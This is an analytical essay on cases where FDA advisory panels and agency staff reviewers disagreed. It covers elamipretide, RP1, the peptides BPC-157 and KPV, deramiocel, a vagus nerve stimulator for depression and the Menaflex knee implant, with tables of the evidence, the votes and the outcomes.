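The FDA's more lasting response was a 2008 proposal to limit in advance how much cardiovascular risk a new diabetes drug's data could fail to rule out. Under the proposal, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio should be below 1.8 before approval and below 1.3 afterwards. The 2007 meta-analysis, with an upper end of 1.98 for heart attacks, would have exceeded both limits. RECORD's main result, with an upper end of 1.16, would have met both, but its result for heart attacks alone, at 1.63, would have exceeded the stricter one. Even with these limits, the two offices could have kept arguing about which outcome to count.

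## Elamipretide, RP1 and BPC-157: panels more favourable than the staff

With eteplirsen and aducanumab, the FDA approved drugs that most of its panel had voted against. In three later cases, a panel backed products that the agency's reviewers doubted: elamipretide for a rare disease of the heart and muscles, RP1 for melanoma, and the peptides BPC-157 and KPV, which telehealth companies want pharmacies to be allowed to make. The FDA has since approved elamipretide and RP1. Panels were not backing every product, since one voted against deramiocel in the same month that RP1 and the peptides were considered.

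### Elamipretide

Barth syndrome is a genetic disease of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. It damages the heart, weakens the muscles and causes debilitating fatigue. About 150 people in the United States have it, and the FDA had not approved a treatment for it before September 2025.

Stealth Biotherapeutics spent years seeking approval for elamipretide, which it now sells as Forzinity. The FDA declined to consider the drug for full approval in 2021. In 2024 a panel supported it 10 to 6, though BioSpace reported that even the members in favour were equivocal. Gerard Berry, a Harvard paediatrician who has treated patients with the disease, called the choice "just impossible" and voted yes because he could not justify withholding a medicine that might help. That is an understandable reason to want a drug on the market, but it does not require concluding that the drug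 works.

The FDA rejected elamipretide in May 2025 despite the vote, but suggested that Stealth reapply for accelerated approval. Stealth reapplied, addressing the agency's concerns about manufacturing and safety without submitting new data, and the FDA approved the drug four months after the rejection.

The approval relied on the extension of the TAZPOWER trial, in which ten patients all took elamipretide and their knee strength improved. The extension had no placebo group, and the reviewers objected that it did not directly link the improvement to the drug. This objection seems worth taking seriously, because a strength test depends on effort and practice, and patients who know they are taking a promising drug may push harder. In the first part of TAZPOWER, each patient took both the drug and a placebo, in random order, and the distance they could walk in six minutes improved about as much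 on the placebo as on the drug.

A large trial of elamipretide was impossible with 150 patients in the country, and people usually defend thin evidence in very rare diseases on those grounds. But a placebo comparison was possible, since the first part of TAZPOWER included one. Any trial in this disease will still be small enough to miss a modest benefit, so the walking result doesn't show that the drug fails.

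Charu Gandotra, the cardiologist who led the clinical team, recommended against approval. Hylton Joffe, who directs the office responsible for heart, blood, hormone and kidney drugs, signed the approval anyway. BioSpace compared this with the 2023 approval of Elevidys, when Peter Marks, then head of the biologics centre, overruled his reviewers.

So the official sided with the panel and overruled the reviewers. In a tally of how often the FDA agrees with its panels, this case would have counted as a disagreement in June 2025 and an agreement by October. As with aducanumab, the legal basis changed after the panel voted, because the FDA had not yet proposed the accelerated route. This time the change led to the outcome the panel had supported.

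### RP1 and how to count a response

RP1 is a herpes virus that the company Replimune engineered to destroy cancer cells and provoke an immune response against them. Doctors inject it into tumours and also give the patient nivolumab, one of a widely used class of immunotherapies called PD-1 drugs. Replimune developed the combination for patients whose melanoma had grown despite treatment with a PD-1 drug.

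The FDA turned RP1 down twice before approving it (Doherty, 2026, *How RP1 Plus Nivolumab Overcame Two CRLs to Win Approval in Melanoma*). In July 2025 the agency said that the main trial, IGNYTE, was not an adequate and well-controlled study, largely because its patients were too varied to separate RP1's effect from nivolumab's. In April 2026 it cited problems with both IGNYTE and the larger trial meant to confirm the result. The FDA accepted Replimune's third application in June and scheduled a panel for July 30.

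All 140 patients in the IGNYTE group used to support approval received both drugs, so the trial had no comparison group. Their cancer had progressed after at least eight weeks on a PD-1 drug, and each patient had an injectable tumour at least one centimetre across. The main measure was the share of patients whose tumours shrank substantially or disappeared, as judged by independent reviewers.

The reviewers used a modified version of RECIST, the standard scoring system for cancer trials. A radiologist picks several "target" tumours at the start and adds up their diameters. If the total later falls by at least 30%, and the cancer has not grown elsewhere, the patient has a partial response. If all the tumours disappear, the response is complete.

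Measuring response by the total size of a patient's tumours works well for a drug that travels through the bloodstream, because the drug reaches every tumour. It works less well for a drug injected into a tumour. Suppose a patient has a 30 mm tumour that doctors inject and a 20 mm tumour that they leave alone. If the injected tumour disappears and the other doesn't change, the total falls from 50 mm to 20 mm. This counts as a partial response even though the treatment did nothing beyond the injected tumour, and melanoma usually kills by spreading.

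The staff made this objection in the briefing document and added others. Doctors had reinjected patients after their cancer progressed, biopsies and surgery had interfered with some of the measurements, and Replimune had reclassified some patients' tumour types after the fact. The staff then recounted the responses:

| Count | Responders | Patients | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replimune's count | 47 | 140 | 33.6% |
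| Staff's count, ignoring responses in patients with every target tumour injected or no target tumour at the start | 22 | 140 | 15.7% |
| Staff's count, leaving those patients out altogether | 22 | 89 | 24.7% |

These responder counts follow from the percentages and group sizes. The staff's two rates therefore seem to describe the same 22 responders, and to differ only in whether the 51 patients the staff said nobody could properly assess are counted as failures or left out. Counting them as failures gives a minimum response rate, but it is rather harsh on patients whose results were unclear. By Replimune's count, 25 of the 51 had responded, about half, which is twice the rate among the other 89. We would expect such a gap if injection shrinks the injected tumour more reliably than it shrinks other tumours.

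Replimune's best answer was an analysis of only the tumours that doctors had not injected, which gave a response rate of 28.7%. This addresses the objection more directly than the staff's recount, which would still include the patient in the example above. The rate is also not far from the staff's 24.7%, so the two sides were closer on the size of the effect than it seemed from their argument.

The company also had to show that nivolumab alone would not have done as well. It argued that only 5% to 7% of such patients respond if they continue on a PD-1 drug. Even the staff's lowest estimate for the combination, 15.7%, has a 95% confidence interval that starts at 10.1%, so the combination beats this benchmark whichever count is used. But the benchmark is a weak point because it comes from other patients. Michael Wong, IGNYTE's lead author, said that the trial's patients were harder to treat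 than most, as two thirds had cancers that had resisted PD-1 drugs from the start. But the trial admitted only patients with tumours that doctors could inject, who may have had a better outlook than others.

Survival was a much weaker part of the case. Patients lived for a median of 32.9 months, but the staff said the company's survival analysis wasn't "interpretable", according to *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* (Gardner, 2026). The staff were right, because without a comparison group nobody can tell how much RP1 contributed. The median time to progression or death was 3.6 months, so much of the later survival may reflect other treatments or slow-growing disease.

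Wong also complained that the FDA had advised Replimune on the trial's design, at a time when these patients had no real alternative, and had since changed how it interprets data. The company pointed out that in 2024 the FDA gave accelerated approval to another melanoma treatment, lifileucel, after a single-arm trial with a 31.5% response rate. The complaint about consistency is fair, although doctors inject RP1 into the tumours they then measure, and they don't do this with lifileucel.

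Investors reacted badly to the briefing document, and Replimune's shares fell by about 38%, according to Carey in *Replimune’s rollercoaster*. Two days later the panel voted 10–3 that the trial's results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful". The FDA granted accelerated approval on August 6, a week after the vote. *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the approval depends on a Phase 3 trial comparing the combination with PD-1 drugs or chemotherapy, with results expected in late 2027.

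The FDA's approval announcement (2026) said that one in four patients responded, for a median of nearly 14 months. Replimune's figures were one in three and 24.8 months. The agency accepted the panel's conclusion but described the drug with numbers close to its staff's. This seems like a sensible way to settle the dispute, and it gives doctors who read the announcement the more cautious estimate.

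Karim Mikhail, acting director of the biologics centre, and Megha Kaushal, an acting deputy director of one of its offices, both praised the approval in the announcement. Their praise doesn't establish whether they overruled the reviewers or the reviewers changed their minds after the meeting. Reviewers aren't bound by what they write in a briefing document. In the package for the deramiocel panel, which met a day earlier, the FDA (2026) warned that the reviewers' conclusions were not necessarily their final position or their office's. The staff and panel clearly disagreed about RP1 in July, but it is only probable that an official overruled the staff in August.

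### BPC-157 and KPV

The peptide vote concerned the FDA's list of bulk ingredients that compounding pharmacies may use (the 503A Bulks List), not the approval of a drug. These pharmacies make medicines to order for individual patients, mostly under state supervision. In 2023 the agency in effect barred them from using more than a dozen peptides (short chains of amino acids), saying the peptides might pose significant safety risks. The peptides became popular anyway. Promoters claim they improve energy, sleep and sex drive, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. supports wider access.

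On July 23, 2026, the panel on pharmacy compounding backed BPC-157 for ulcerative colitis and KPV for wounds and inflammatory conditions, each by 8 votes to 6 with one abstention (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*, 2026). The panel also narrowly endorsed TB-500 for wound healing and MOTS-c for weight loss (Fidler, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, 2026).

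The staff had concluded that the criteria for listing "weigh against" both BPC-157 and KPV. For BPC-157 in ulcerative colitis, they found one trial, reported only as a meeting abstract. Its 46 participants took the peptide as an enema, while most products on sale are injections. Approved drugs for ulcerative colitis are also available. The staff found no human studies of KPV.

Members who voted yes mostly didn't dispute this. Many said that patients were already buying peptides on the grey market and would be safer getting them from a pharmacy, Semuels reported. Anant Vinjamoori, chief medical officer of the telehealth company Hims & Hers, told the panel about a photo of a corner shop in Queens that was selling them. Elizabeth Rebello, an anaesthesiologist on the panel, worried that members were responding to "a market-induced demand" instead of solid science.

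The grey-market argument isn't silly, but it depends on several quantities. Let $g$ be the number of people who now buy a peptide on the grey market, $f$ the share who would switch to a pharmacy, and $c$ the harm each of them would avoid by switching, for example from contaminated vials. Let $n$ be the number of new users that legal supply would attract and $s$ the average harm that the peptide does to each of them. If the peptide has no benefit, listing it reduces total harm only if

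$$f\,g\,c > n\,s$$

Nobody had good estimates of these numbers. For KPV, $s$ is almost completely unknown because of the lack of human studies. Hims & Hers and Noom, a weight-management company, both urged the FDA to let pharmacies make peptides, so $n$ could well be large. Companies with so many customers could move people off the grey market, but they could just as easily attract new users. A real benefit from the peptides would change the calculation, but the staff had found very little evidence of one.

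FDA panels usually consist of academics and researchers, but many of this panel's voting members worked for or advised companies that could promote or dispense peptides. According to Semuels, the votes for BPC-157 came largely from members who represented or advised telehealth companies. One was Haleem Mohammed, chief medical officer of Gameday Men's Health, who voted yes on both peptides and cited "medical freedom" as one reason. If two of the eight supporters had stepped aside because of such links, the vote on BPC-157 would have been tied 6–6.

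People who run clinics know things about patients' behaviour that academics may not, including how many already inject products of unknown origin. But a panel could hear that as testimony without giving a vote to people whose employers stand to gain from the outcome.

The vote doesn't change what pharmacies may do. To add a peptide to the list, the FDA has to go through a lengthy public rulemaking, which still lay ahead when the panel voted. The agency could still follow its staff's advice rather than the panel's.

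### Deramiocel, which the panel voted down

The FDA's staff and its panel on cell and gene therapies agreed about deramiocel, Capricor's therapy for the heart disease that develops in boys and men with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The therapy is made of cells grown from donated heart tissue. On July 29, the day before it considered RP1, the panel voted 9–3 that the data did not provide "substantial evidence" that deramiocel works (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*).

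Capricor's first application, which the FDA rejected in July 2025, relied on a trial called HOPE-2. According to slides the FDA showed the panel, Capricor planned to enrol 84 patients but stopped at 20, of whom 16 completed the study. After learning which patients had received the drug, the company changed its analysis plan and converted the results to a different scale.

The new application relied on HOPE-3, a randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial. Capricor reported that the trial met its main goal, a benefit in arm function, and its key secondary goal, a slower decline in the heart's pumping ability. The company put the slowing of muscle disease at 54%, which an investigator called "extraordinary in Duchenne", according to BioSpace's *Capricor Heads Back to FDA With Pivotal Results for DMD Cardiomyopathy Therapy*. As reported, this was far better evidence than elamipretide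 or RP1 had.

The main dispute at the panel meeting was which version of the statistical analysis plan should apply. AJMC (2026) reported that the FDA relied on an earlier version, while Capricor argued for version 3.0 because it had finalised that version before unblinding. Several members called the results statistically and clinically fragile. A company that can choose its analysis after seeing who got the drug can usually find one that gives a favourable result, and the history of HOPE-2 gave the staff a reason to be wary.

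Capricor then submitted two-year follow-up data and further analyses, and the FDA moved its decision date from August 22 to November 22, according to CGTLive's *FDA Extends Deramiocel Review for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* (2026). On November 20 the company disclosed a second rejection. In an unusual statement, the agency also accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" in the key study, including breaches of blinding and after-the-fact changes to the analysis plan, according to Wu's *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (2026).

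These two accusations are more serious together, because finalising a plan before the official unblinding protects against bias only if nobody learned the treatment assignments earlier. If the blinding had already failed, Capricor's main defence of version 3.0 would be much weaker.

Capricor disputes the FDA's account. Its chief executive, Linda Marbán, said that the company never received a regulatory letter the agency had described, and that it would pursue every available path (Corbit, 2026, *A Letter That Never Arrived*). The FDA has posted its rejection letter online (Hobbs, 2026, *Watchdog Wednesday*), so outsiders can at least compare the agency's reasons with the company's description of them.

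### Evidence, question wording and membership

| Product | Main evidence | What the panel voted on | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elamipretide | Ten patients, no placebo group | Support for the drug | 10–6 in favour | Accelerated approval, September 2025 |
| RP1 | 140 patients, no comparison group | Whether results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful" | 10–3 in favour | Accelerated approval, August 2026 |
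| BPC-157 | One trial with 46 people, given as an enema | Adding it to the pharmacy list | 8–6 in favour, one abstention | Needs a rule |
| KPV | No human studies | Adding it to the pharmacy list | 8–6 in favour, one abstention | Needs a rule |
| Deramiocel | Randomised, placebo-controlled Phase 3 trial | Whether there was "substantial evidence" of effectiveness | 9–3 against | Rejected, November 2026 |

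The panels voted against the only product whose main evidence was a randomised Phase 3 trial and in favour of a peptide with no human data, so trial design alone doesn't explain the votes.

RP1 and deramiocel make the most useful comparison because they went to the same committee on consecutive days. The evidence justifies part of the difference in how the two were judged. Advanced melanomas rarely shrink without treatment, so a trial without a comparison group can still show that a treatment shrinks tumours. Arm and heart function in Duchenne patients decline slowly and unevenly, so a treatment effect is visible only against a control group, and the FDA and Capricor disagreed about that comparison for deramiocel. By this reasoning, elamipretide's knee-strength result should have been less persuasive than RP1's tumour responses, since patients can get better at a strength test without any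 drug. The narrower vote for elamipretide fits this.

The wording of the questions probably mattered too. "Substantial evidence" of effectiveness is the legal standard, and a member who thinks a drug is promising but unproven has to vote no. The RP1 question was easier to answer yes to. The staff who criticised RP1 mainly argued that IGNYTE was not an adequate and well-controlled trial, and a member could agree with them and still find the results evaluable and clinically meaningful. The question also combined those two claims, so a no vote could mean either that the data were too messy to judge or that the benefit was too small to matter.

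If the FDA had asked the deramiocel question about RP1, the result might have been closer. Reversing it would have required four of the ten supporters to change their votes, a large but plausible shift. For elamipretide, two changes would have produced a tie. Berry's explanation suggests that at least some of those ten voted yes because they wanted patients to have access, and they might have answered a question strictly about proof differently.

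The peptide question differed more, because members had to decide what pharmacies should be allowed to do. That invites arguments about the grey market and personal freedom, which the staff's evidence review could not settle. A member could accept every factual statement in the briefing document and still vote yes, so the 8–6 result shouldn't count as eight experts finding that BPC-157 works.

The FDA could avoid much of this confusion by asking panels to vote separately on what the data show and what the agency should do, as it does with device panels. An official who follows the panel on access and the staff on evidence could then say so plainly.

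Panel membership is most likely to have decided the peptide votes, where the margin was small and the supporters had extensive commercial ties. It also mattered for eteplirsen, where the consumer and patient representatives made the vote on accelerated approval much closer. Elamipretide is a harder case because the doctors who know most about a disease with 150 patients are the ones who treat them. Leaving those doctors off the panel might make it more detached but would make it less informed. Berry had no reported financial stake, and a conflict-of-interest rule would not cover the kind of attachment he described.

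The FDA also sometimes approves doubtful drugs without its advisers' support, as it did in 2025 with Blenrep and Zusduri after panels had voted against them. It first rejected elamipretide despite the panel's backing and then approved it without a new vote, which suggests that the panel's support helped Joffe but was not decisive. The panel probably had more influence on RP1, since the FDA had refused the same trial twice and reversed itself within a week of the vote.

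## Vagus nerve stimulation and Menaflex: devices authorised over staff objections

Nobody outside the FDA knows whether an official overruled the reviewers of RP1. Two older device cases are much better documented, because a Senate committee investigated one and the FDA investigated the other. In 2005 the agency approved an implanted vagus nerve stimulator for depression, and in 2008 it cleared a knee implant called Menaflex. Reviewers opposed both, but Daniel Schultz, who then ran the device centre, authorised them after panels had taken a more favourable view.

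### Premarket approval and 510(k) clearance

The FDA requires premarket approval for the riskiest devices. The company has to provide "reasonable assurance" that its device is safe, meaning that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks, and effective, meaning that it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of the intended patients. The evidence should come mainly from well-controlled studies, but the rules also let a company compare its patients with a historical group who did not get the device. A company that wants a new use for an approved device files a supplement and has to meet the same standard.

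Most other devices that need permission go through clearance, also called the 510(k) route after a section of the law. By default, the law puts a new device in the highest risk class, where it needs premarket approval. The company avoids this if the FDA finds the device "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the difference must not raise new kinds of safety or effectiveness issues.

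A company on the 510(k) route therefore doesn't have to prove that its device helps patients. A new device can be equivalent to a predicate that barely works. A cleared device can also serve as the predicate for the next one. FDA's *Review of the ReGen Menaflex* (2009) calls the result "predicate creep", in which small differences accumulate until the latest device has a different material, power source or place in the body from the original.

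### What the depression trials showed

The Cyberonics stimulator is a battery-powered generator that surgeons implant in the left side of the chest, with a wire running to the vagus nerve. The FDA approved it for epilepsy in 1997. Some epilepsy patients then reported changes in mood, so the company tested it in people whose depression had resisted other treatments. In October 2003 Cyberonics applied to add depression as an approved use.

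The main source on what followed is the Senate Finance Committee's *Review of the FDA's Approval Process for the Vagus Nerve Stimulation Therapy* (2006), a staff report based on internal FDA documents and interviews. It gives the results of the three most important studies. In each, a patient "responded" if their score on a standard depression scale fell by at least half.

| Study | Comparison group | When measured | Response rate |
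|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 60 patients | None | 12 weeks | 31% |
| Same pilot | None | One year | 45% |
| Randomised trial, 235 patients | Patients whose implant stayed off | 12 weeks | 15% against 10% |
| Follow-up of that trial, with every implant on | 124 patients in a separate study of usual care | One year | 30% against 13% |

The randomised trial failed. With groups of this size, a five-point gap is compatible with anything from about 3 points in favour of the inactive implant to 13 points in favour of the active one. The follow-up results look much better, but its two groups were not randomised. One group had agreed to surgery and knew their devices were on, while the other had not had surgery. The first group could also change their medication during the year.

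More than a dozen reviewers worked on the application, including psychiatrists from the drug centre. Before the company applied, one expert from that centre had warned that the evidence amounted to a failed development programme and that his centre would not have accepted it for review if the product had been a drug. He called comparisons with historical patients "extremely unreliable" in depression. The team wanted a new randomised trial because nothing else could separate the device's effect from a placebo response or from the effects of the drugs patients were also taking.

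Cyberonics insisted that such a trial would be unethical and impossible to run, then offered to run one after approval. A reviewer reasonably found this puzzling, since the ethical and recruitment problems would remain once the device was on sale.

### The panel vote, the refusal and the reversal

Early in 2004 the staff recommended refusal. Schultz, who then headed the office that evaluates devices, told them to send Cyberonics a list of deficiencies instead. He later told the Senate investigators that he liked to give companies "a second bite at the apple". The reviewers decided that the company's answers had not fixed the problems and again recommended refusal. Schultz then told them to convene a panel.

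The director of the review division asked Schultz what the FDA would do if the panel recommended approval despite the weak data. Schultz told the investigators that a panel agreeing with the staff would have added support for refusing the device, which was true but did not answer her question.

On June 15, 2004, the panel voted 5–2 for approval with conditions, such as restricting the device to patients for whom four or more treatments had failed. The members had agreed that, without a randomised study, they could not tell how much of the response was a placebo effect, but most still found reasonable assurance that the device worked. According to an assessment by the insurers' association Blue Cross and Blue Shield, a poll of members showed that the recommendation rested more on the device's safety than on strong evidence of efficacy. The FDA employee who organised the meeting described it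 as "very unusual, emotional, not data driven". Three days later, one member wrote that they would have opposed the device if they had voted at the start.

The vote was fairly good evidence that outside experts wanted these patients to have another option, but weak evidence that the stimulator worked. The FDA sent Cyberonics a refusal on August 11.

Hundreds of letters and phone calls followed, and the company took its case to the health secretary's office. In September it submitted further analyses of the existing studies. The review team considered them in November and again recommended refusal, with one abstention and no dissent. Schultz, who by then directed the whole centre, then met the company with four members of the team but without their managers. He told the investigators that he had not meant to exclude the managers. The drug-centre expert objected that he had been asked not to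 discuss the need for repeated controlled trials, which he thought should be the focus of the meeting.

Around the same time, a deputy commissioner suggested a randomised withdrawal study. Researchers would randomly select some of the patients who had already responded and turn their stimulation down or off. If the device worked, those patients should relapse more often than the others. The study needed no new surgery, and turning the current down rather than off would help with blinding, because patients can usually tell when the device is on. The FDA got "push back" from the company, and after December there was no further discussion of a study before approval.

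The staff's final memorandum, in January 2005, recommended refusal. The director of the device evaluation office added her signature, although the form had no line for it, because she expected Schultz to overrule her and wanted her agreement with the team on record. Schultz issued a conditional approval letter in February and the final approval on July 15. Cyberonics had to follow 1,000 patients for five years and run a randomised comparison of different currents in 450 patients. Neither study included a group without stimulation, so neither could replace the trial the reviewers had asked for.

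### The case for approving the stimulator

Schultz acknowledged the failed trial in his internal memorandum. He wrote that the short-term comparison did not "come close to reaching" statistical significance, so the device either had no effect or needed longer to show one. He thought the long-term data favoured the second explanation.

The best support for Schultz's view is how long the responses lasted. In the follow-up, 13% of patients with the stimulator had a sustained response, compared with 4% of those on usual care. Cyberonics argued in its reply to the Senate report that its patients had been ill for an average of 25 years, that almost 20 treatments had failed them, and that 60% to 70% of those who responded were still responding after two years. One would expect a placebo response to fade over that time, particularly in people with such a history. The FDA's rules also allowed historical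 comparisons, so Schultz was not ignoring the legal standard.

The agency defended him on similar grounds. It said that many people with severe depression would otherwise end up in an institution, and that officials occasionally overrule staff after weighing the data, expert opinion and medical need, according to California Healthline's *FDA Official Overrode Objections on Device, Senate Panel Says*. Cyberonics also complained that the Senate staff had not interviewed specialists in resistant depression. This criticism is fair if the report is used to judge whether the device works, but the Senate staff had said they did not assess the data themselves.

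Medical need is a reason to accept more uncertainty, and these patients had few options, but need is a weaker reason to skip a feasible test of whether a surgical implant has any effect. The withdrawal study would have addressed the main doubt, and the FDA had a good opportunity to require it before approval.

The public could not judge the dispute because the FDA didn't disclose it. In its published summary, the agency wrote that the device centre had "concurred" with the panel, but did not mention the August 2004 refusal or that more than 20 scientists and managers had opposed approval. Officials justified the omissions by citing a policy of not disclosing internal deliberations. As with elamipretide, a count of how often FDA decisions matched panel votes would have included this case as a match.

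### Medicare's refusal and the RECOVER trial

Despite the FDA's conclusion, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, refused in May 2007 to cover the treatment for resistant depression, ruling that it was "not reasonable and necessary", according to a decision by the HHS Departmental Appeals Board. In February 2019 it began to cover the device for depression, but only within an approved trial. *Vagus Nerve Stimulation (VNS) for Treatment Resistant Depression (TRD)*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, specifies a double-blind, randomised, placebo-controlled trial lasting at least a year. The FDA's reviewers had wanted a very similar trial in 2004.

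In RECOVER, a trial of this kind, 493 adults received the implant and were randomly assigned to have it on or off for 12 months (Conway, Aaronson and colleagues, *Vagus nerve stimulation in treatment-resistant depression*, 2025). Defenders of the device had argued that the original trial was too short and its current too low. *Vagus nerve stimulation (VNS)*, a later review, repeats this argument. RECOVER largely removed the objection about length.

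The trial missed its main goal, as patients with active stimulation did not spend significantly more time in response between months 3 and 12 than the others. Several other measures favoured the device, including ratings by clinicians at the trial sites (p = 0.004) and by patients (p = 0.049).

Those two ratings are the most open to bias. Active stimulation caused more shortness of breath, and voice changes are a common side effect, so some patients and clinicians could probably guess who was being stimulated. Off-site raters who did not know the assignments also found more time in partial response with the device on (p = 0.006), which is harder to dismiss. There may also have been a bias in the other direction. According to WashU's *Vagus nerve stimulation relieves severe depression*, Conway pointed out that the control patients knew their devices would be switched on after a year, which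 may have affected how they felt.

The studies without random assignment remain much more favourable. *A Review of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Disease* cites one of 795 patients in which 67.6% of those given the stimulator and usual care responded at some point over five years, compared with 40.9% of those given usual care alone. HealthDay's *Nerve Stimulation Halts Depression In More Than 20% Of Patients* (2026) reported that in a follow-up of RECOVER, more than 20% of patients with the implant had essentially no symptoms after two years, by which point the trial no longer had an untreated group. Cyberonics gave a similar two-year figure of about 20% in 2006.

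The device may plausibly provide a modest benefit to some patients, but it did not meet the main goal of either large sham-controlled trial. The reviewers were right that the 2004 data could not show that it worked, although they had not shown that it was useless. LivaNova, the current manufacturer, has begun asking Medicare to reconsider its coverage, according to Open Minds' *LivaNova Initiates Process With CMS For Reconsideration Of National Medicare Coverage*.

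### Menaflex and the three submissions

The meniscus is a pad of cartilage that cushions the knee. When it tears, surgeons usually trim away the damaged part, an operation called a partial meniscectomy. ReGen Biologics, a New Jersey company, made a collagen scaffold to fill the gap and encourage new tissue to grow.

In the early 1990s, FDA reviewers told ReGen that it would probably need premarket approval. The company started a randomised trial comparing its scaffold with partial meniscectomy, but the early results did not show that the scaffold was effective on the measures chosen in advance. Meanwhile, the FDA had been clearing surgical meshes for more and more parts of the body, including the shoulder. ReGen changed course and argued that its scaffold was a surgical mesh too.

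| Submitted | Use that ReGen proposed | Reviewers' view | FDA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | Repair of soft tissue, including the meniscus | A new intended use, with new risks | Refused, July 2006 |
| December 2006 | Reworded, as an aid to surgery | Inadequate performance data | Refused, August 2007 |
| July 2008 | Chronic meniscus injuries only | Not equivalent | Cleared in December 2008 for chronic and acute injuries |

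In the second refusal, the reviewers objected that the tissue the scaffold grew did not appear to help patients. A year after surgery, patients with the scaffold had 73% of their meniscus tissue, compared with an assumed 50% after partial meniscectomy, but they did no better on pain, function or X-rays.

ReGen complained that the FDA was comparing its scaffold with the standard operation, when the law refers to predicates. The agency's lawyers agreed in 2008 that the law did not let it demand proof of clinical benefit on the 510(k) route, which greatly weakened the reviewers' case. The reviewers also objected that the scaffold did not belong on that route because the FDA had never cleared a mesh for use inside a weight-bearing joint. The official overseeing the dispute thought he had also asked the lawyers about this, but they never gave him an answer.

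### Pressure from Congress and the 2008 panel

ReGen also alleged unfair treatment. It had some reason to complain, since reviewers had met the company in February 2006 without revealing that they had just issued a refusal, which the agency then retracted. FDA investigators later attributed this to mistakes and poor communication, and criticised the agency for never looking into the allegation.

In December 2007 the company's supporters in Congress, two senators and two representatives from New Jersey, began calling the FDA. The head of the FDA's legislation office called the pressure the most extreme he had seen. The commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, agreed to a 90-minute meeting with the company in January 2008 and told Schultz afterwards to follow the science and the law. He then pressed for a fast decision on the third submission. The reviewers rejected it within weeks, and in September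 the director of the device evaluation office also concluded that the data did not support clearance. Schultz took the application to a panel instead of refusing it.

The panel met on November 14, 2008, after about half the usual preparation time. Members got their papers one week in advance instead of three to five, and several standing members could not attend. ReGen had asked the FDA to remove one standing member, add sports-medicine specialists, leave out any statistician and keep the reviewers out of the meeting. It argued that traditional orthopaedic surgeons earn money from partial meniscectomies and would be biased against a rival treatment. The concern about the peptide panel was the opposite, that its members had links to companies that stood to gain.

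The investigators found no sign that ReGen had chosen any panel members. The standing member sat out because he had already advised the FDA on the device. A statistician attended, and several interviewees praised the panel's expertise. But Schultz asked for sports-medicine specialists and barred the reviewers from speaking. Someone outside the review division rewrote the reviewers' questions for the panel. An official who had learned of the device only a few weeks earlier presented the FDA's case and consulted the reviewers during breaks.

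Schultz covered their main concerns. He had also asked a separate group of FDA scientists to assess the application independently, and they also recommended refusal.

Members were confused about whether to compare the scaffold with other meshes or with surgery. They generally agreed that the scaffold was basically safe and about as effective as its predicates, though they agreed less about acute injuries. One member remarked that there was no evidence that meshes for shoulder repairs, one of the predicates, were particularly effective, so Menaflex was "at least as equivalent, if not better". This was probably a correct use of the legal standard, but it is very little help in deciding whether a patient with a torn meniscus should have the implant.

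### A panel as the reason to overrule staff

The panel did not vote, because the device centre does not customarily ask for votes on 510(k) devices. Schultz nevertheless wrote that the members had "clearly and unanimously" found the scaffold at least as safe and effective as comparable products. The panel's statistician had declined to give an opinion on safety. The reviewers had two days to reconsider, and all still recommended refusal. The director of the device evaluation office reversed her earlier conclusion in a memorandum that quoted the panel at length but did not analyse the company's data.

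Schultz cleared the device on December 18 and dated his explanation two days later. He didn't address the reviewers' objections either. The clearance also covered acute injuries, although ReGen's own consultants had accepted that the data showed no benefit for them. The company had omitted the limit to chronic injuries from the panel's materials.

Schultz told the investigators that nobody had pressured him into the decision and that he trusted the panel process. He may well have been sincere. One interviewee recalled the commissioner advising him to follow the panel because "this is going to blow up". An official under that pressure has a strong motive to defer to outside experts, because any judgement of his own will look political.

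In both device cases, the panel met after the reviewers had recommended refusal. Consulting a panel at that point can only make authorisation more likely, because agreement with the staff leaves the outcome unchanged and disagreement gives the official a reason to authorise the device. This is sometimes right, since reviewers can be too strict and wrongly refusing a device also harms patients. But the panel needs to hear the staff's full case, and its answer has to be relevant to the official's decision.

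The stimulator panel heard the staff's objections, but its vote was mostly about safety and access. The Menaflex panel heard the staff's objections second-hand. Schultz justified the stimulator decision with his own reading of the data, which others could later dispute, but for Menaflex he cited the panel instead of giving his own argument. The FDA's investigators called this "excessive reliance" on the panel and said the record was too thin to tell how much outside pressure had mattered.

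The FDA's investigators found many departures from normal procedure in the Menaflex review but no proof that anyone had dictated the result. The commissioner, who had left by then, declined to be interviewed. Lurie (2009), writing for Public Citizen in *FDA Internal Review Slams Knee Device's Approval Process*, went further and called the report confirmation of corruption. ReGen disputed the report's facts and motives, according to Citeline's *ReGen Challenges FDA Report's Facts And Motivation*.

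### The attempt to undo the clearance

The FDA followed the report's recommendation to re-examine the science with people who had not worked on the original review. In March 2010 it held a second panel, which found the implant reasonably safe but wanted more analysis of its effectiveness, according to MedCity News' *FDA wrong to clear ReGen Biologics knee implant* (2010). On October 14 the agency announced that it should not have cleared the device, as Faegre Drinker's *CDRH "Knees" ReGen by Rescinding Its 510(k)* (2010) reported. According to AORN's *FDA to Rescind Marketing Clearance for Menaflex Collagen Scaffold*, the agency had concluded that Menaflex differed from its predicates in purpose and technology, which was essentially the objection the reviewers had made in 2006.

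The FDA then rescinded the clearance, and Ivy Sports Medicine, which had acquired the device, sued. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the company. The FDA had relied on agencies' general power to reconsider their own decisions, but the court held that it could not use that power here because Congress had provided a specific procedure for moving a device into a higher risk class, with public notice and a chance to comment. One judge dissented and would have let the agency correct its mistake.

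A sensible reason for the majority's position is that a company invests on the strength of a clearance, and other companies may rely on the device as a predicate. By September 2009 the FDA had already received an application that cited Menaflex. But the ruling also means that undoing a clearance can be a slower and more public process than granting one. The FDA cleared Menaflex five months after the third submission, and almost six years later its attempt to reverse the decision had failed in court.

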